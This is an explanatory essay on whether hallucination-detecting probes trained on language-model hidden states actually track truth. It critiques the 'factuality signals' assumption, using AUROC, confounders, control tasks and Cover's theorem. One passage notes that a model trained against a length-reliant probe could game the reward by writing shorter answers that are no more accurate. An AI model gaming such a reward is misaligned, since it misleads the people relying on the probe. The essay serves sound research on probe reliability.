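# Do factuality probes detect truth? The "factuality signals" assumption examined

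## What a factuality probe is and how it is trained

A factuality probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and estimates from them whether an answer is true or false. Researchers build these probes to catch hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong or unsupported. Readers often can't spot a hallucination from its wording, and looking up the facts takes time and money. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) puts the price of search-based checking at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims. A probe costs far less because the numbers it needs already exist once a model has processed the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that the probe's own calculation takes less than half a millisecond.

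Probes often do well at this task, but it is less clear what their success means. A probe might be detecting something that tracks whether the answer is true, or something that only happened to correlate with truth in the examples its builders collected. Either can produce the same good score because of how people build and test probes.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final token's hidden state at the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

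Llama-2 7B, a model used in much of this research, has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A 20-token answer therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, which are by-products of training the model to predict text. Whether some combination of them correlates with truth has to be tested.

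Most probes use a single hidden state per answer, so researchers must choose a token and a layer. They usually choose the last token of the answer, since its hidden state can carry information from the whole question and answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares this token with the last token of the prompt. At that point the model hasn't written anything, so a probe can detect only signs that a hallucination may be coming.

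Papers differ on which layer to probe. *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact middle layer. *LUMOS* (2026) describes training a separate probe for every layer and keeping the one that does best on a development set. The choice may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues searched for the best layer instead of using the middle one, they usually gained less than a percentage point, though in one case they gained nearly two.

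### The first truth probes

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) later applied the technique to true and false sentences in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

The researchers assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. A true statement used the right entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one used an entry from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They fed each statement to a language model and saved the hidden state at its final word. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five topics to classify statements as true or false, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b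 and 83% with Llama-2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are for the best of five layers tried, which inflates them a little. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model that predicts text well to have some internal record of whether the last statement was true, because this affects what is likely to come next. They argued that "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while a true sentence would be followed by something different. Their results fit that argument, but the paper's title goes further than the experiment supports. Most of the statements were not the model's own, and on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer.

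### Collecting answers and fitting the classifier

Researchers today build probes in much the same way. They first collect answers, some right and some wrong. *LUMOS* uses exactly one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and takes the incorrect one from the model's own output where it can. This pairing is sensible because the probe then can't succeed just by recognising which questions are hard. Wang and colleagues instead let the model answer each question once and sort the answers by correctness.

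Wang and colleagues then label the answers, using a different test of "true" for each type of question. They mark a trivia answer true if it exactly matches a listed answer, and an arithmetic answer true if the final number is right. For medical questions, they use a separate program to score how well the answer agrees with a reference answer, and count any score above 0.3 as true.

Long answers need finer labels because one paragraph can mix correct and invented details. Han and colleagues split such answers into single claims and save one hidden state for each. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a language model with web search to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with the model's label in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with planted errors, the model caught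 about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unaltered details. Probes are trained on labels like these, including the incorrect ones.

The experimenters then run each question and answer through the language model and save the chosen hidden state. The language model itself stays frozen. What remains is a table with one row of numbers per answer and a label at the end of each row, and the simplest classifier for such a table is logistic regression:

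p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the estimated probability that the answer is true. (Some probes, among them the one that Obeso and colleagues built, output the probability of a hallucination instead, which only flips the scale.)

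Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.2. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, so p is about 0.55. Training finds the values of w and b that push p towards 1 on answers labelled true and towards 0 on answers labelled false.

A two-layer network first computes several hundred different weighted sums of h and replaces the negative ones with zero, then applies the logistic formula to the results. This lets it separate answers that no single weighted sum could, for example if the answers labelled true were exactly those in which two particular numbers in h had the same sign.

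This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* points out that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a multilayer probe can compute the target itself. A good score from a multilayer probe is therefore weaker evidence that the language model had already computed the target. The practical gain may also be small. Han and colleagues tried boosted decision trees, another flexible classifier, and found them only marginally better than logistic regression.

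### One answer from start to finish

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked how much NASA spent developing a pen that could write in space. The model answered that NASA had spent nothing, because it is not possible to write in space. This answer is labeled "hallucination", and the error is in the reason it gives.

Suppose the model is Llama-2 7B and this answer is among the training examples. The experimenters join the question and answer into one text and run it through the model up to layer 16. They save that layer's 4,096 numbers for the last token and attach the label 0, for false. *LAFaCT* uses a two-layer network with 512 hidden units as its classifier, which it calls a proxy classifier.

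Suppose the probe gives this answer p = 0.7 early in training. The penalty for a false answer is −ln(1 − p), here about 1.20. Training shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the penalty. In plain logistic regression, it would subtract a small multiple of 0.7 × h from w, so that similar hidden states score lower. If p later drops to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.22. Training does the same for all the other training answers and goes through the whole set 20 times.

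The entire answer gets one label, so the training data doesn't mark the clause about writing in space as the faulty part. The classifier receives only 4,096 numbers and the label zero, with no explanation of what a pen is or what NASA did.

Once trained, the probe can score unlabelled answers. In an example from Han and colleagues, a model wrote that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Their probe gave this false claim a 0.4838 probability of being true, which is just low enough to classify it correctly as false if the cut-off is 0.5.

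### Scoring a probe with AUROC

A probe can rank answers well even if its scores fall in the wrong range for the chosen cut-off. Most of the literature therefore reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one.

Suppose a probe gives three true answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true answer with a false one. The true answer scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the true answer at 0.4 with the false answer at 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, accuracy is only four out of six, because the probe misclassifies both answers in that pair.

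Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. In the example, replacing every score with one minus itself would leave only one of the nine pairs in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.11.

One of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers had an accuracy of 62% but an AUROC of 0.76 on sentences written by OPT-6.7b. It classified too many sentences as true, and a higher cut-off raised its accuracy to about 71%. More recently, Obeso and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71 on the same task.

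### Held-out data and distribution shift

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that it has found a real pattern. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels at random, which left no pattern to find, their classifier still got 62.5% of its training examples right, because a network of that size can partly memorise them. With the correct labels, it got 86.4% right on the training examples and 71% on a topic left out of training.

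Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and score the probe only on that. Wang and colleagues set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing and another 100 examples for tuning. When a dataset has several answers to one prompt, a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) avoids this by keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set.

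Held-out answers of this kind still come from the same source as the training answers, with the same style of question, the same labelling rule and usually the same model writing them. In use, a probe will be applied to other material. The difference between its training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-2 7B by training on all but one of five question sets and testing on the one left out. A classifier on the last token's hidden state, their supervised version of a method named HaloScope, fell from an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.66. Their own method fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

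Some changes hurt performance less. Han and colleagues found that a probe built on a small Llama model lost little or nothing on claims written by larger Llama models. On claims from GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company, their probes scored 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 on claims from the models they were trained on.

A shift can also reverse a classifier's predictions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that saw only the wording of statements, not a language model's hidden states. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because a pair of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false. On the same switch, an earlier published probe on the hidden states of Llama-2 13B was 7% accurate, and its counterpart on the 70B model was 55% accurate.

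### What the probe has found

Obeso and colleagues (2025) use probes to flag invented names and dates while a model is still writing a long answer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to supply the reward when training a model to hallucinate less. Wang and colleagues trace their proxy classifier's score back to individual tokens using attribution, a calculation that divides a model's output score among its inputs or internal parts. They assume that the classifier has learned to rely on "factuality signals", their term for the features that let it tell true answers from false ones.

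A probe trained only on hidden states and labels can reach a high AUROC on held-out answers but a much lower one on a new set of questions, so a high score alone doesn't show what the probe detects.

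## The claim that a probe must rely on factuality signals

Wang and colleagues presented LAFaCT at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and put its central assumption in a footnote. The footnote defines factuality signals as whatever "discriminative latent features" the classifier "inevitably learns to rely on" when it separates factual answers from hallucinated ones. "Latent" means the features are in the hidden states rather than in the visible text. The footnote is attached to a sentence that makes a stronger claim, presented as an intuition, that these signals are "encoded in specific tokens" and that attribution can therefore trace them to their source.

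The definition assumes very little, but the sentence it is attached to claims much more. How much of that claim the paper needs depends on how it uses the proxy classifier.

### How LAFaCT works

LAFaCT responds to two weaknesses in earlier detectors. Probes that use a single token can miss evidence elsewhere in a long answer, while methods that pool every token's hidden state include many tokens unrelated to the facts. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the few tokens that matter and analyse only those.

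They first train the proxy classifier on the last token's middle-layer hidden state to give a probability that the answer is true. They then use an attribution method called DeepLIFT to divide this probability among the numbers that represent each token before the model's first layer, rather than using the probability itself to catch hallucinations. DeepLIFT compares the real input with an attribution baseline, here a row of padding tokens, and gives each input number a share of the resulting change in the output.

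Each token enters Llama-2 7B as 4,096 numbers, so it receives 4,096 shares. Wang and colleagues square the shares, add them up and take the square root, which gives one score S per token. This score can't be negative, so it reflects how strongly a token moved the probability but not whether it moved it towards true or false. A softmax function then converts the scores into fractions that add up to 1 across the answer:

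C_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_j e^(S_j)

The paper calls C_i the token's Factual Criticality. Suppose an answer has four tokens with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their fractions are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. LAFaCT keeps the highest-ranked tokens until their fractions add up to at least 0.8, so here it keeps the first two.

A second network then takes over. It receives the middle-layer hidden states of the selected tokens, goes through them in both directions and produces 512 numbers that represent the whole answer. Training moves answers with the same label closer together and answers with different labels further apart. For a given training answer, let θp be the angle to another answer with the same label and θn the angle to one with the opposite label. The penalty is

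max(0, cos(θn) − cos(θp + m))

with m set to 0.25, so it disappears once θn is larger than θp by at least that margin. To classify a new answer, LAFaCT finds the five most similar true answers and the five most similar false answers in the training set, and chooses the label whose five are more similar on average.

On Llama-2 7B, LAFaCT reached an average AUROC of 0.863 over five question sets, which cover trivia, conversation, common misconceptions, school arithmetic and medicine. Wang and colleagues report a lead of 3.2 percentage points over the strongest rival, MIND, but averaging the five MIND scores in their table gives a lead of about 3.1. The lead was over four points on the arithmetic and medical questions, where the average answer is longer than 100 tokens. On trivia, where answers are a few tokens long, another rival, Factoscope, did very slightly better than LAFaCT. These results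 fit the idea that selecting tokens helps most when there are many to choose from.

### Six premises

Wang and colleagues don't lay out their assumption as a formal argument. But to get from a good score on held-out answers to words that carry information about truth, one needs something like the following premises:

1. A classifier that beats chance on new data uses discriminative features, which are properties of the hidden state whose distribution differs between answers labelled true and answers labelled false.
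2. These features are the factuality signals.
3. The features follow whether the answer is true.
4. The features are also present on new questions and tasks.
5. The features sit in specific tokens.
6. Attribution finds those tokens.

The first premise is close to a theorem. A probe computes its score only from the hidden state, so if the hidden states of true and false answers had the same distribution, their scores would too, and the AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 on fresh answers therefore means that the hidden states contain at least one feature that helps distinguish true answers from false ones, even if that feature is only the score itself.

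The word "reliably" is needed because a probe can beat chance by luck on a small test set. The misconception set has 817 questions, so testing on a quarter of them gives about 204 answers. If half of those answers were true, a probe that had learned nothing would still score above 0.54 about one time in six.

Discriminative features are easy to find. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate truthful from hallucinated answers in three chat models, and that they worked best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral.

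The second premise only introduces a name, so no experiment could refute it. Any of the other four could be false without changing LAFaCT's AUROC of 0.863. The probe might rely on a confounder, or on one feature for trivia and another for arithmetic. The features might also track truth without belonging to any particular word.

A statement can be false because of how its parts combine, even if no single part is an error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Neither the name nor the city is an error by itself, since Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years. The error depends on the whole statement, most of which is in the prompt, but LAFaCT gives Factual Criticality scores only to tokens in the answer.

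The phrase "factuality signals" therefore has two readings. On the weak reading, it means whatever features let the proxy classifier separate the two labels on data like its training data, and this requires only the first two premises. On the strong reading, it means truth-tracking features, which still indicate whether an answer is true when their usual correlates are removed or reversed. This reading, which is used in tracing truth to words, requires all six premises.

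### How the name invites the strong reading

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warn about "suggestive definitions", new technical terms whose everyday meanings imply claims nobody has argued for. One of their examples is "reading comprehension", used as the name of a prediction task. "Factuality signals" has the same problem. If the footnote had called them "separating features", few readers would have assumed they had anything to do with facts.

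The LAFaCT paper uses "factuality signals" in both senses. Its introduction describes hidden states as widely thought to encode "more direct and fundamental factuality signals" than a model's output probabilities. Its method section cites Azaria and Mitchell as proving that the last token's hidden state is rich in such signals. Azaria and Mitchell never trained LAFaCT's proxy classifier, so they can't have proven anything about the features it relies on. In these passages, the term must mean information about truth in the language model, whether or not anyone trains a probe.

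The labels are also an imperfect measure of truth. An agreement score of 0.3 separates "true" from "false" answers to the medical and conversational questions, while the cut-off for news summaries is 0.9. Wang and colleagues say they chose these values to keep the numbers of true and false examples roughly comparable. That is a sensible way to get usable training data, but it isn't a reason to think the cut-offs match the boundary between true and false answers.

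On the conversational questions, LAFaCT beat its rivals at all three cut-offs tested, with an AUROC of 0.891 at 0.3, 0.925 at 0.6 and 0.913 at 0.9. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. But an answer with an agreement score of 0.5 is "factual" at the first cut-off and a "hallucination" at the other two, even though the answer and the facts are the same. The footnote's definition would apply equally well to whatever features the classifier learned at each cut-off.

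*Grounding Probes* acknowledges a similar limitation in its own experiments. Its training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so a good test score can't show whether its probes track the intended property or only the convention.

Better labels would not remove the problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers need well-settled, unambiguous claims to train and test a probe. On such claims, truth will coincide with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Researchers can add negated sentences to a dataset quite easily, but finding every such property and separating it from truth is much harder.

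The word "generalization" causes a related confusion between the first premise and the fourth. Lipton and Steinhardt note that it can mean success on held-out examples from the same source or on a different population, and that mixing up the two makes systems look more capable than they are. LAFaCT's AUROC of 0.863 is evidence of success on held-out examples from the same source, while its drop to 0.74 on question sets left out of training bears on success on a different population.

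### Is reliance on these signals inevitable?

The word "inevitably" is too strong even on the weak reading, because training can fail. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels, their classifier partly memorised its training examples even though there was no pattern to find. Such a classifier would do no better than chance on new answers and would have no discriminative features to rely on. DeepLIFT would still divide up its output, and the softmax fractions would still add up to 1, so LAFaCT would select "fact-critical" tokens from a classifier that had learned nothing about facts. The footnote should add the condition that the classifier beats chance on answers it hasn't seen.

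Now suppose the classifier does beat chance, but every false answer in the dataset is longer than every true one. If the hidden states carry enough information about length, a probe could reach an AUROC of 1 by using length alone. Length would then be the factuality signal by the footnote's definition. That probe would give a low score to a long, correct answer from outside the dataset and a high score to a short, false one.

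Nothing in the training procedure guarantees that a probe will use a truth-tracking feature, even if one is available. The penalty depends only on the scores and the labels, so two features that match the labels equally well on every training example can achieve equally low penalties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes fitted to data in which the true answer always coincides with the answer the model was supposed to give. Fitting can't distinguish truth from agreement with the intended answer on such data, and the resulting probe can fail later even though the truth is still linearly recoverable from the hidden states. So showing that a model encodes truth would not establish that a given probe uses it.

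Real datasets are less extreme, but length is still a confounder. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from two models tended to be longer than correct ones. The length of a single answer alone gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Mistral 7B. EigenScore, an internal-state method that Wang and colleagues also use for comparison, got 0.75 and 0.69 on the same questions, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89.

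Some labelling rules make this problem worse. The same paper examined labels based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and found that answers of over 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cut-off, and so were labelled false, whether or not they were accurate. LAFaCT doesn't use ROUGE labels, and EigenScore isn't a trained probe, so these results don't prove that LAFaCT relies on length. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by reporting how well length alone predicts the labels on their question sets, but they didn't.

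Misconceptions that the model outputs with confidence raise a different difficulty. Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the prompt. They measured this by blocking the model's attention to the subject and recording how much its next-token predictions changed. They classed an error as driven by an association, like the one between Obama and Chicago, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. About 16% of the errors met this criterion.

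They then trained separate probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. For LLaMA, probes on the last token's hidden state had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary errors but only 0.69 on association-driven ones. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability LLaMA assigned to its own answer was no better than chance at detecting association-driven errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

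Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the result is true. Part of this finding is unsurprising, because their sorting rule selects errors that depend on the subject at least as heavily as a typical correct answer does. 0.69 is also still better than chance, so some discriminative features remain. But a probe that tracked truth itself would be unlikely to do so much worse on one kind of falsehood than on another.

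*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found a similar pattern by grouping questions according to how often the things named in the question and answer occur together. As the association became stronger, the model became more confident and more consistent even when it was wrong. Every detector performed worse, and most were barely above chance in the group with the strongest associations. Wang and colleagues blame a firmly held misconception for one of LAFaCT's own errors, accepting a false answer about dinosaurs.

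### When the weak reading is enough

Even so, LAFaCT's benchmark lead is a fair measure of performance on those question sets. A detector only has to rank held-out answers well, and it can do that with any feature that separates the labels. Wang and colleagues retrained the supervised rivals on the same data, so those methods had access to the same confounders, though LAFaCT may have been better at exploiting them.

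LAFaCT requires even less of its proxy classifier, which only has to lead to a useful selection of tokens, because the second network is itself trained on the labels. Wang and colleagues tried several proxy designs that varied in accuracy, and the full system did about equally well with each. The final score therefore doesn't seem to depend on the proxy having found any particular feature.

The weak reading also has some scientific content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a successful probe shows that a model's internal state carries information about the probed property. The information may be indirect, because the state may be more closely tied to something else that correlates with that property. Such a result is still useful, for example when choosing which layer to study next.

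Relying on a confounder becomes a problem when someone wants to trust a probe's score on new data without labels to check it against, because the confounder may relate to truth differently there. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reversed such relationships and found that many existing probes followed the confounder instead of the truth.

Even an ordinary change of subject matter can make a probe perform worse. When Cheang and colleagues grouped their prompts by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, association-driven errors made up about 1% of wrong answers in the least popular group and nearly 30% in the most popular. A developer who tested a probe mainly on obscure people could get an excellent AUROC and then see it drop on questions about famous people, whom many users probably ask about. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination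 Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compares the search for a general hallucination detector to the long dispute over polygraphs.

Training a language model against a probe, as *Features as Rewards* does, also requires more than the weak reading. If the probe relied on length, the model could earn a higher reward by writing shorter answers that are no more accurate. Telling a reader which words in an answer are wrong requires even more, because the features must track truth, occur in those words and be recoverable by attribution.

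Claims about what a language model represents need a different kind of evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that a model has something like a belief. The representation a probe reads should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite verdicts and rewording a sentence doesn't change its verdict. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. Wang and colleagues tested accuracy and, by holding out one question set at a time, came close to testing consistency across subjects. They didn't test coherence or use, and a hallucination detector can outperform others on a benchmark without meeting either standard.

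## What a probe's success does and does not prove

When people say that a probe works, they may mean that the classifier fits the labels of its training examples, that the hidden states contain information that predicts the labels of new answers (the labelled property is "decodable"), or that the language model uses this information when it writes. A classifier can fit its training labels without predicting the labels of new answers, and it can predict those labels from information that the model never uses.

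### Fitting the training labels

Hidden states contain so many numbers that a linear probe can fit any labels on a small dataset. This follows from a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already credited several earlier authors with proving the central result.

Three points on a plane can be labelled true or false in eight ways. If the points don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the true points from the false ones in every case. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, and a line can separate at most 14 of them. For example, no line works when the points form a square with one pair of opposite corners labelled true and the other pair labelled false.

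The same holds in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position. For d + 1 points, this means that no single flat surface contains all of them, as a line would if it ran through all three points on the paper. More generally, let n be the number of points and m the number of weights in the classifier, counting the constant b as a weight. The number of labellings the classifier can fit is

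C(n, m) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose m−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves this by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. If no such boundary can, the new point has only one possible label. Forcing the boundary through a given point leaves one fewer free weight, which gives C(n + 1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1). The total is 2ⁿ, or every possible labelling, when n is no larger than m, and exactly half of all labellings when n is twice m.

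A linear probe on Llama-2 7B has 4,096 weights and a constant, so m is 4,097. On TruthfulQA, a question set on common misconceptions, Wang and colleagues have about 513 answers for training after setting some aside for testing and tuning. If the hidden states are in general position, a linear probe can perfectly fit any of the 2⁵¹³ ways to label these answers. LAFaCT's proxy classifier can represent any boundary that a linear probe can, though its 20 passes through the data may not be enough to reach a perfect fit.

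A perfect fit to the training set also doesn't show that a probe will classify new answers correctly. Adding one answer from outside the training set brings the total to 514, still far below 4,097, so some perfectly fitting probes will classify the new answer as true and others as false. Cover called such a point ambiguous. His analysis left out two effects that help in practice. Points in the same category may bunch together, and training tends to place the boundary midway between the categories. A probe that succeeds on new answers must be benefiting from effects like these.

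Real probes overfit in this way. In *Grounding Probes*, a linear probe on the 5,120-number hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but 0.801 on test answers. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers before training raised the test AUROC to 0.894. A heavier penalty on large weights worked slightly better.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on new examples can show that it has memorised individual training examples, but not that it has memorised something found in both the training and test sets, such as a particular word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this second kind of memorisation. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe uses hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags.

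A probe could do well at tagging by memorising each word's tag, even if the hidden state contained nothing about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which uses Hewitt and Liang's method, gives the example of memorising that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang's control task therefore assigns each distinct word a random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. If "walk" is assigned the adjective tag, it is tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising words and memorising their tags, which also works on test sentences because words recur.

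Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but its higher accuracy on random tags shows that it had a much larger capacity to memorise.

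A far smaller hidden layer raised the network's selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off some of a probe's units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. LAFaCT's proxy has 512, but it does a different task and may need more units than their probes did.

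Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so some of the extra accuracy may come from the probe memorising words.

However, the control score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its hidden states. The method got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may help with the control task even though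 its labels are random. This seems right, since hidden states contain information about which word the model has just read.

Factuality probes need a different control. Most answers appear only once, so if each answer gets its own random label, memorizing the training labels doesn't help on the test set, and any probe scores about 0.5. Researchers would have to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the person a question is about.

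*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for the position of a hidden state in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will succeed, which happens more often with states from early positions. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, preserving only the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

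A probe can be highly selective and still rely on a confounder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property a probe is trained to find.

### A probe with one truth feature and one confounder

Suppose each hidden state contains just two features. One tracks truth and is 1 higher on average in true answers than in false ones. The other is a confounder, perhaps the answer's likelihood, and is 2 higher on average in true answers. Within each group of answers, the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1.

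With plenty of data, a linear probe will settle on weights in the proportion

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the list of gaps, (1, 2), and Σ records the variances of the features and any correlation between them. Both variances are 1 and the correlation is zero, so Σ doesn't alter the proportion, and the weights are also in the proportion (1, 2). The confounder gets twice the weight of the truth feature because its gap between the labels is twice as large.

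The probe's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ( w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

A random true answer outscores a random false one by an average of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Each score has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the difference between them has a variance of 10. The true answer therefore scores higher with probability Φ(5/√10) = Φ(1.58), or about 0.94, where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability.

If the same probe is used on data where the confounder has the same average in true and false answers, the average difference falls to 1 while the variance stays at 10, so the AUROC is Φ(0.32), or 0.62. If the confounder's gap reverses, the average difference is 1 − 4 = −3 and the AUROC is Φ(−0.95), or 0.17. The probe then usually ranks the false answer above the true one, even though the truth feature is unchanged.

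The same formula gives the AUROC of probes that use only one of the features:

| Test data | Both features | Truth feature only | Confounder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training data | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Confounder's gap removed | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Confounder's gap reversed | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

On data like the training data, the truth-only probe looks the worst of the three, so a researcher who chose by benchmark score would discard the only one that keeps working. The right-hand column also shows what would happen if the hidden states had no truth feature. Training would still yield an AUROC of 0.92, and adding a truth feature would raise it by only 0.02. A score of 0.92 or 0.94 is therefore very weak evidence that a truth feature exists.

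An ordinary control would not reveal the problem either. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would score 0.5 on new answers, so the confounder-only probe would have a selectivity of 0.42, almost as high as the 0.44 for the probe that uses both features. Shuffling labels only among answers with the same confounder value would work much better, because a control probe could then reach 0.92 from the confounder alone, and the two-feature probe's selectivity would drop to 0.02. But researchers can run this test only for confounders they have thought of and can measure.

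### Probes learn the labels they are given

The same training procedure works for any other label that can be predicted from the hidden states. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trains them to recognise sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

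Wang and colleagues came close to testing this when they varied the agreement score an answer needed to count as "factual" in CoQA, a set of conversational questions. With the cut-off at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, LAFaCT's AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.93. LAFaCT learned all three definitions of "factual" about equally well, so these results give no reason to treat any one of them as the truth.

The three sets of labels overlap, though. An answer that scores below 0.3 is labelled a hallucination at every cut-off, and one that scores above 0.9 is always labelled factual, so only the answers in between change labels. If there are few of them, a single feature could account for all three results, and the experiment would show little about how readily the method adapts to new labels. Wang and colleagues don't report how many there are. A sharper test would compare the three trained detectors' outputs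 for these answers. If the output for an answer fell once the cut-off rose above that answer's original score, it would depend on the labels, because the answer itself hadn't changed.

### Reading another model's hidden states

A successful probe may reveal nothing about what happened inside the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, a separate language model called the observer reads source passages, a question and a finished answer, but writes nothing. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates whether the answer contains anything the passages don't support.

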